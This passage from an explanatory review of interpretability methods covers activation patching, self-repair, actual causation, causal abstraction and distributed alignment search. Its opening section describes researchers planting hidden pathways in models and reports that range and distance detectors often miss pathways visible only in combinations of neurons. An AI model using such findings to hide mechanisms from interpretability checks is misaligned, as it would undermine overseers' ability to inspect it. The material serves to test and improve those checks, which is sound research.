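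In later layers, some of the planted pathways also keep every neuron within its natural range, and only the combination of activations is unusual. For these cases, Liu and Chen added a version that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones. The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They are ranges over four models and two tasks.

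| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' method | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Forcing later neurons into their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving towards natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a small, typical-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger change.

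They also applied the range test to models without planted pathways. With standard edits, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. However, when they barred DAS from the main natural directions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. The low rate with standard edits is reassuring only about hidden pathways that are visible in single neurons. On the planted pathways, the same test detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those visible only in combinations of neurons.

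### Training edits to stay natural

Training can also make the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, 81–100% of its successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Nothing in the optimisation favoured the model's own mechanism over an easier route.

One remedy is to penalise unnatural activity during training. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that relied on a planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty seems to work only if the search can find a natural mechanism.

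Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss. If a patch is supposed to give one variable the value u and leave another at w, they average natural activations from inputs that have both values, then penalise the distance between the edited activation and that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering DAS's accuracy (the share of patches that produce the predicted output).

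In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this loss alone instead of on behaviour reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. It also improved accuracy on groups of classes that were absent from training. The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways can still be active when the distance is smaller. It also needs natural examples with the right combination of values. Their language-model dataset contained few, so they had to generate more. In the toy network, no input produces h1 = 1 with h2 = 0, so no such examples can be generated.

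### Should edits stay within natural states?

These problems are a reason to prefer edits that produce natural states, but strictly requiring such edits would exclude harmless experiments, such as patching c in the small network. It would also limit what an edit can reveal about later layers. If everything those layers receive matches some natural run, their output matches that run too, so a different prompt would have shown the same response without an edit. The edit can still show how the earlier activations depend on one another.

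The rule is also not sufficient in the form researchers can apply. They don't know the full set of natural states, so they rely on distances, ranges and averages. All three can fail to detect Liu and Chen's planted pathways, and the average of the two class-A activations was itself unnatural. Grant and colleagues more modestly recommend that researchers test their edits in several contexts and report any divergence that affects later layers.

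Whether a state is "natural" also depends on the set of inputs considered. The toy network is normally run on four inputs, but its equations accept other numbers. With x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 6 without any edit. Setting h2 to zero is therefore useful to someone worried about unexpected inputs, because it reveals a response that never occurs in the four normal runs. Similarly, a pathway in a language model that is inactive on a few thousand test prompts may be active on a prompt nobody has tried.

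The output of 6 is a correct prediction about the input (1, −1), but it is misleading about how the network gets 2 on input 10, where the ReLU term contributes nothing and h2 contributes 1.

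## Redundancy, compensation and causal chains

Even an edit that keeps a network in natural states can mislead us about causes. Suppose two activations, a and b, can each be 0 or 1 in any combination, and both are 1 on the current run. The table shows the output of three possible later computations when we set one or both activations to 0.

| Later computation | Unedited | a = 0 | b = 0 | Both 0 |
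|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Max behaves like Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, and min like their AND gate. With max, someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both lowers the output by 1. With min, the single effects add up to 2, twice the joint effect. The single effects add up to the joint effect only in the last row.

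### Causes that hide one another

Philosophers call the max case overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw was a cause if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers rely on this test and therefore systematically miss redundant causes. Redundant causes can differ in what they respond to. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, while both feed a component that predicts country names. If that component's activation levels off once either neuron is active, ablating one when both are active hardly changes it.

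A single attention head can produce the same pattern. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both carry the value 1 and gives no weight to a third that carries 0, so its output is 1. Attention weights sum to 1, so if we ablate the score of one position, its weight moves to the other and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we ablate both scores, which moves the weight to the third position.

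Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of several components usually add up, as in the last row of the table, so ablating any one of them has a visible effect. There is better evidence of a related pattern called preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a network, the counterpart of Billy's rock is a backup component that contributes more when the main one is missing. Mueller expects single ablations to find the main component but not the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, because with full compensation neither ablation would have a visible effect.

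A circuit can reproduce a behaviour with everything else ablated and still leave out a component that was active and sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where ADDER gates sum their inputs. It proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one incoming connection for each OR gate, so the gate's other inputs can be left out.

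### Testing a cause with other variables held fixed

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused what on a particular occasion. They test whether the outcome depends on a variable after setting some of the others to chosen values. According to Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

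1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. For some setting of other variables, changing X would have prevented the outcome. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under that setting, even if we apply only part of the setting or return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. This prevents "dropping a match and sneezing" from being the cause of a fire.

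In the max case, if we set b to 0, the output equals a, so it depends on a. When a is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so the rest of the second condition also holds. Therefore a = 1 is a cause of y = 1, and by the same reasoning so is b = 1.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. For max, a = 1 is then not a cause by itself, because holding b at 1 guarantees an output of 1. The cause is a = 1 and b = 1 together. For min, each activation is a cause by itself, so this definition distinguishes the two functions.

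Preemption requires a more detailed model, with variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's hasn't. Billy's rock didn't hit, so we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would still break without it, whichever actual facts we held fixed.

An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* amounts to this test. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. If the backup heads are held at their original outputs, the logit difference falls by a further 0.57, which would still leave it at about 1.7 on average. The test therefore shows that the main heads helped to cause the size of the model's preference for the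 right name, but not that they caused the preference itself. Ablating both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so this circuit is more like max than like a sum.

### Which settings, and how many

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, whether something is a cause can depend on which settings we regard as possible. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. A is a cause under every version of the definition. Under the earlier versions, B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms. But B is a cause if A could also have dumped 50, because B's 60 would then have determined whether the fish died. To apply the definition to a network, we would have to decide which activations a component could have had, which is hard, as we have seen.

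Halpern's restriction to actual values avoids this problem but still gives some counterintuitive results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Yet without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. Halpern suggests excluding the situation with poison and no antidote as too abnormal.

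Something similar happens in a network if one component adds 1 to the output and a later one reads this and subtracts 1. Freezing the later component and ablating the first changes the output from 0 to −1. The first component then counts as a cause of the 0, although ablating it alone would have left the output at 0.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. If we add variables to the max case that record whether a alone, b alone or both together produced the output, a = 1 and b = 1 are separate causes under Halpern's version. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a strength, because it focuses debate on which model is appropriate. In interpretability, dividing a network into finer components can therefore change which causes we identify.

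The other drawback is that finding a set to hold fixed can take a long search. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing whether one of them was a cause could mean trying every subset of the other 143, about 10⁴³ in all. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value was a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. Checking a proposed set takes only one rerun, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a set in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) places the general problem in a higher complexity class under the earlier definition.

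*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts Halpern's version partly because it is easier to compute, and looks for causes among a network's inputs. For internal components, researchers need shortcuts. Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components, and also injecting high activations into inactive components to see whether the behaviour appears. The runs needed for the ranking in *Conditional Co-Ablation* increase in proportion to the number of components, but the ranking requires knowing which part of the circuit to remove first.

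### Chains that don't carry through

The simple test also fails for chains of causes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Let B, D and S be 1 if the boulder rolls, the hiker ducks and the hiker survives:

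D = B
S = max(1 − B, D)

B, D and S are all 1. Setting D to 0 changes S to 0, so survival depends on ducking. Setting B to 0 changes D to 0, so ducking depends on the boulder. But setting B to 0 leaves S at 1, so survival does not depend on the boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the intuitive answer that the boulder is not a cause of survival, since no permitted setting makes it one.

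Mueller quotes two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee transitivity in a chain from A through B to C. Every path from A to C must pass through B, and every possible value of B must be one that some value of A can produce. The boulder example violates the first condition because the boulder threatens the hiker directly. Neurons and attention heads usually violate it too, since the residual stream carries their outputs past any particular later component.

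According to Mueller, chains would be transitive if the intermediate step were the entire residual stream after a layer, because everything has to pass through it. But that satisfies only the first condition, since a single neuron can move the stream only in certain directions and the output may depend on different ones.

This affects how researchers build circuits. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3 of a numbered list. Their circuit of sparse autoencoder features combined a mechanism for copying earlier list elements with one for finding the next number. The second mechanism seemed to begin at an attention feature in layer 3, which had no incoming connections. The method included only features that affected the final prediction, so the circuit didn't show what activated this one.

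Mueller repeated the analysis with the activation of the layer-3 feature as the target, instead of the difference between two logits, and found a chain of causes. Features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing sequences. A second chain started with features for all commas and narrowed to features for commas in lists of numbers.

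Mueller assigned these labels by hand. The result doesn't show whether the earlier features' effects on the prediction cancelled out, as in the boulder example, or were too small to pass the threshold. Either way, a feature could help produce the output without having a measured effect on it. But including every local cause would make circuits unreadable. The new analysis also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the particular texts in the dataset. Mueller recommends keeping some local causes, testing them on more varied data, and reading each arrow in a circuit only as a claim about the two components it connects.

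### Later layers that compensate

A component's direct effect on a logit is what it adds through the residual stream, without any response from later components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests in most layers of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. We might expect it to do more, because later components lose information they need.

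"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts. It ablated one layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then added to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

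*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda therefore doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

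Compensation can occur even when no one replaces any activations. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) reports that storing the weights of ten heads at lower precision reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but reduced the output by only 0.54, so about two thirds of the loss did not reach the output. The study deliberately used a poor rounding method, so these figures illustrate the effect rather than what happens in a well-compressed model.

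### Whether the edit creates the compensation

McGrath and colleagues describe two tiny models in which ablation has no effect. In both, x = u and y = x + f, where u is the input. They differ in f:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both models, but for different reasons. In the first, f cancels x on every run, so the edit removes both x and the cancellation. Nothing takes over from x, and x makes no difference to the output on balance. In the second, x supplies the whole output on every unedited run. The alternative value of f occurs only under an edit, because x otherwise always equals u. Like the ReLU term in the toy network, this alternative value is a real property of the code but not part of how the network normally produces its output.

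Much of the compensation in language models resembles erasure. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to small groups of neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution in the normal run and cancel less once the head is ablated. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects and lowers the logit by only 0.3. The 0.7 counts as self-repair by their definition, even though the neurons have only stopped subtracting it.

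This kind of opposition is common even without edits. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layers' contributions on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (exact opposites would score −1). When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

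Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, claim more generally that self-repair is a relationship already present in the unedited network. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly linearly, whereas the contribution of a component that switches on only when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. Most of the 68 worked against the signal.

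These results are good evidence against an emergency switch for those directions, but they don't establish that all self-repair has a single explanation. The main experiment covered one task and one token position. On IOI, three of the ten heads that the edit could affect didn't follow the rule.

Normalisation is a clearer case of compensation that depends on the edit. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, which reduces the divisor and amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating it amplifies the rest by 2%. The logit falls to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

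Every normal run includes the division, but the amount of amplification depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the scale rose in 91% of cases with resampled values and in all cases with zeros. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, perhaps because swapping a neuron's value for one from a matching statement doesn't necessarily shrink the stream. Researchers can measure normalisation's contribution by repeating the ablation with the scale frozen.

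The backup heads in GPT-2 small lie between the two tiny models. About 80% of the growth in their importance remained when *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the scale, so their response isn't mainly an effect of normalisation. They are already partly active in the unedited run, where they contribute 0.57, and Rushing and Nanda report that they copy names in some ordinary text. The ability to copy names, and to do so less when earlier heads have already done it, is therefore part of how the network normally works. But the extra 1.11 they contribute after the ablation results from the edit and doesn't belong in an account of how the model answered the original prompt.

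## Causal abstraction

Even a complete list of the components that caused an output doesn't tell us which algorithm they carry out. The toy network reads its two inputs as a binary number, and at least two simple algorithms do the same:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | P = x1, Q = x1 + x2 | y = P + Q |
| B | P = x1, R = x2 | y = 2P + R |

A and B are both right on all four inputs, so we have to compare the network with each of them under matching interventions to tell whether it implements A, B or neither, as in the earlier example of adding three numbers.

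### Two routes to the same result

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write the requirement as an equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm). L_i is the network after an intervention i, and Run gives the values of all its variables when the computation finishes. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. If both give the same values for every intervention under consideration, the algorithm is an exact transformation of the network.

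For algorithm A, we align P with h1 and Q with h2. Suppose we set h2 to 2 on input 10. The network then has h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and y = 3, which translates to P = 1, Q = 2 and y = 3. Setting Q to 2 in the algorithm gives the same three values, so the equation holds for this edit.

Exact transformation puts few limits on how τ mixes activations. Constructive abstraction is stricter because each variable of the algorithm must have its own group of activations. The groups may not overlap, and each variable's value may depend only on its group. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment combines three operations: ignoring some activations, merging others into groups, and merging values. For example, a network might compare two numbers a and b with two neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both are zero if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive if they aren't. We can merge the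 neurons into one variable, then merge its values into "same" and "different".

Researchers haven't agreed on how strict the relation should be. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stronger version, in which every step of the algorithm must also correspond to some part of the network. Most experiments test something weaker than any of these definitions, because they use only interchange interventions and usually compare only outputs.

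### Sixteen interchanges

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patching experiments in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The toy network has four inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source inputs. To test Q, we copy h2 from the source run into the base run. Algorithm A predicts an output of P from the base plus Q from the source. These are the network's actual outputs:

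| Base input | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | **6** (predicted 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | **6** (predicted 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The algorithm is right for 14 of the 16 pairs, or 87.5%. In both failures, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the ReLU term adds 5. For comparison, an edit that did nothing would score 6 out of 16, because the base and source inputs have the same h2 in six pairs.

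The score depends on which pairs we test. It would be 50% if 00 were the only source and 100% if 00 were never a source, so Geiger and colleagues include a probability distribution over interventions in the definition. If the base and source are always the same input, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm.

### New variables for the same network

Algorithm B needs something in the network that equals x2. Neither h1 nor h2 does, but their difference does. We can therefore describe the network with p = h1 and r = h2 − h1:

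p = x1
r = x2
y = 2p + r + 5·ReLU(−r)

This is a translation in the sense introduced earlier. We copy r from the source run and leave p at its base value. In the original variables, this means setting h2 to the base value of h1 plus the source value of h2 − h1. Since r is 0 or 1 on every input, the ReLU term stays at zero, and the output is 2P + R for all 16 pairs. Copying p instead also succeeds on all 16 pairs, whereas copying h1 to test algorithm A succeeds on 14.

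Geiger, Harding and Icard call this combination "abstraction under translation". One first describes the system with new variables, then looks for a constructive abstraction. Under their principle "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of it in this sense. They are inclined to accept this necessary condition as sufficient too, at least if the aim is to explain one well-defined behaviour, but they take seriously the worry that a translation can itself supply too much of the algorithm's structure.

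One of their examples is a circuit that takes two pairs of values and checks whether the values match in both pairs or in neither. A variable D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but D1 and D2 are equal exactly when it does, so we can define a new variable that records it. The circuit then looks like one that checks each pair separately and compares the results. But setting "the first pair matches" to false in this description requires fixing D1 and also replacing D2's function with one that reads only the second pair. Many people would hesitate to say that the original circuit compares two intermediate results. Subtracting h1 from h2 is a much more modest change, but the principle alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. With no limit on translations, almost any algorithm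 can be matched to almost any network.

An abstraction also helps us say what a part of a network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria: the part carries information about some property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The variable r meets all three for the second digit. It always equals x2 in unedited runs, the output depends on it, and if we set it to 1 on input 10, the network returns 3, the answer for input 11.

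### What stays fixed

Both algorithms contain the variable P = x1, which is 1 on input 10. If we ask what the output would have been had P been 0, they give different answers:

| Algorithm | Stays fixed | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network agrees with each algorithm if we make the edit specified by that algorithm's alignment. For algorithm B, that edit changes h2 as well as h1, because h2 − h1 has to stay at 0. This gives the same activations as input 00. So this interventional counterfactual has the same answer, 0, as the backtracking counterfactual that changed x1, even though the input remains 10.

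These are the two edits we considered earlier, when we removed the information that x1 = 1 from h1 alone or from both activations. The choice of the other variables determines what the edit preserves, and therefore which of the two edits we make and which counterfactual we test. For instance, patching one direction in a language model's residual stream preserves everything perpendicular to that direction. If the researcher meant to preserve the model's other concepts, and those concepts aren't perpendicular to the patched direction, the experiment tests a different counterfactual from the intended one.

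### Learning the translation

We found h2 − h1 by inspection, which isn't feasible in a layer with hundreds of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), whose learned directions were at issue in the dispute over dormant pathways, finds a translation by training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the procedure:

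1. Choose an algorithm, one of its intermediate variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations on both.
3. Multiply both sets of activations by the same orthogonal matrix, which rotates the coordinate system.
4. Replace k of the base run's rotated coordinates with those of the source run, rotate back and finish the base run.
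5. Make the corresponding interchange in the algorithm, compare the two outputs, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring them closer.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 over many pairs changes only the matrix. The network's weights and the algorithm stay as they were. If k is 1 and u is the learned direction, with length 1, the edit is

new activations = base + [u · (source − base)] u

The earlier small network, with coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, shows why the rotation matters. In one version, the network computes a score from its two activations and outputs "true" if the score is positive. Suppose we copy the first activation from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately would then output "true", but the network's score is −0.26. Each activation mixes both inputs, so copying the first activation doesn't copy exactly the first input. If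 we undo the tilt before copying, the score is 0.08 and the output is "true".

### Finding an algorithm in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have used to study relational reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

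They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, in which the objects were random vectors, until it also answered perfectly for new objects. They then ran DAS with 640,000 interchange examples. As baselines, they searched groups of neurons for the best match and took the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. The table shows interchange accuracy in the first hidden layer; guessing gives about 50%.

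| Intermediate variables | DAS, best setting | Search over neurons | Closest neuron alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Someone looking only at individual neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't use the natural algorithm, but the algorithm fits perfectly after a rotation of the layer. The scores are the best of three training runs and come from the examples used to train the rotation, so they somewhat favour DAS. But the same method failed to find the first object's identity, so it probably couldn't have fitted just any hypothesis in so small a network. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to an untrained network, accuracy rose above chance only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

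Next they searched for the identity of the first object within the dimensions that recorded whether the first pair matched. Accuracy was again about 50%, so these dimensions seem to hold the relation and not the objects.

A second experiment gave a different result. The language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found 256 dimensions that fitted the variable "the first word implies the second" perfectly. Yet a further search within such dimensions found the identity of a word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The layer apparently stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore shows that swapping this part of the layer changes the output as swapping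 the relation would, but not that the network has already computed the relation at that point.

DAS can also miss an alignment that exists. In the toy network, changing x1 from 0 to 1 moves (h1, h2) by (1, 1), and changing x2 moves it by (0, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart. A rotation keeps the axes perpendicular, so no rotation separates the two digits, and DAS would give algorithm B an imperfect score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues point out that the method doesn't strictly require a rotation, and Grant and colleagues define it with any trainable invertible function. Allowing more functions lets DAS find more genuine alignments but also makes spurious ones easier to find.

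In practice most researchers use linear translations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Researchers also originally had to choose the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

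### Interventions that the test omits

Algorithm B has a perfect score, but it doesn't agree with the toy network under every intervention. If we set r to −1 on input 10, the network returns 2 − 1 + 5 = 6, while the algorithm returns 2 − 1 = 1. No interchange makes this edit, because r is never −1 on a real input. The score covers only values recorded from actual runs, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) goes too far when it describes a perfect score as showing that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

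The restriction is justified because Geiger and colleagues give an activation its meaning by running the network and the algorithm on the same input. On input 11, h2 is 2 and Q is 2, so h2 = 2 means Q = 2. No input produces h2 = 1.5, so this rule gives it no meaning, and we have nothing in the algorithm to compare it with. We can also use the rule to detect a bad alignment before intervening. If we aligned R with h2 instead of h2 − h1, then h2 = 1 would have to mean both R = 1 (because of input 01) and R = 0 (because of input 10).

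*PLOT* (2026) points out that a researcher can compute the score by specifying only which parts of the network to swap and how, without a full alignment map. The researcher can therefore report high accuracy without saying which activations stand for which values.

Recorded values can still form new combinations, which explains why the two algorithms scored differently. A's interchanges combined h1 = 1 with h2 = 0, which exposed the ReLU term. B's interchanges only recreate the four natural states, because every value of x1 already occurs with every value of x2. For example, copying r from input 01 into the run on 10 gives the same activations as input 11. Neither algorithm includes the ReLU term, but A scored lower because its test was more demanding.

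B's perfect score confirms that we can swap the two digits independently. But these edits stay within natural states, so the four unedited runs already show how the network computes y from the resulting activations.

### What a score below 100% can mean

With trained networks, scores often fall between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether a score of 70% means that a hypothesis is mostly right or could be completely misleading, and either is possible.

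A wrong variable can score well if it often has the same value as the right one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each o is the result of comparing two tokens. They then used DAS to search for the final answer. They found it near the end of the prompt, as expected, but an earlier location also had an accuracy of about 0.78. That location turned out to hold o3. A short calculation shows that the score is about what we should expect. Assume that the three comparisons are independent and each true half the time. Patching o3 then gives a different result from patching the answer only if two things happen together:

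- o3 is false on the source input, which has a probability of 1/2.
- "o1 and o2" is true on one of the two inputs and false on the other, which has a probability of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

The expected accuracy is 1 − 3/16, or about 81%, even though the location doesn't hold the answer. An edit that did nothing would score about 53%.

Li and colleagues found the mistake by looking at where the failures occur. Their method links two inputs if swapping works in both directions, then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In the toy network, algorithm A works perfectly within the group 01, 10 and 11, and fails only when 00 is paired with 10 or 11. In the logic task, one group contained the inputs on which "o1 and o2" is false, so the answer equals o3. This suggested "o1 and o2" as a missing variable. Repeating the procedure led them to the full formula, and they concluded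 that the network doesn't use the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

A hypothesis can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues gave a small Gemma model ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by tracking the position of the relevant statement. The hypothesis worked well when that statement was one of the first three or the last, but poorly for the six in between. Prompts chosen because the hypothesis works on them will naturally score high, so they also trained a classifier to predict which new prompts belong to this group. Among the prompts the classifier selected, accuracy was 98%.

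Pîslar and colleagues found a more gradual pattern when they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could patch each number separately. By layer 11, they could patch only the total. In between, several hypotheses about subtotals were partly accurate, and the most accurate used the sum of the first two numbers. They conclude that the network is at different stages of the calculation on different inputs. That is plausible, but a layer that held both a subtotal and the separate numbers might also make these hypotheses partly accurate, because patching either would leave the other unchanged.

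The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers in one step had perfect accuracy in every layer. It specifies no intermediate steps, so it can hardly fail. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report accuracy together with a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies intermediate steps. They also assign different inputs to different algorithms. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, individual algorithms matched the network perfectly on at most about half the inputs, and one combination of two did so on 88%.

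Dividing up the inputs can make a test too easy, however. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to search Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city, and the alignment they found was only 14.3% accurate. When they swapped only among English-speaking cities or only among Spanish-speaking cities, accuracy was about 98%, and they call the representation highly faithful there. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so an edit with no effect would also pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages could have supported the hypothesis, and most of those failed.

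## When any network can be matched to any algorithm

Algorithm B matched the toy network perfectly only after we replaced h2 with a new variable, h2 − h1. Subtraction is a simple change, but if we can choose the new variables more freely, we can give almost any algorithm a perfect score. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem decades ago, when they tried to work out what makes a physical object a computer.

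### Rocks that compute

On a simple theory, an object implements a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes implementation trivial. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states, r1 to r4, and a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. If we label r1 and r3 "A" and r2 and r4 "B", the rock counts as having run the program. For a program that goes through A, A, B, C, we only have to change the labels.

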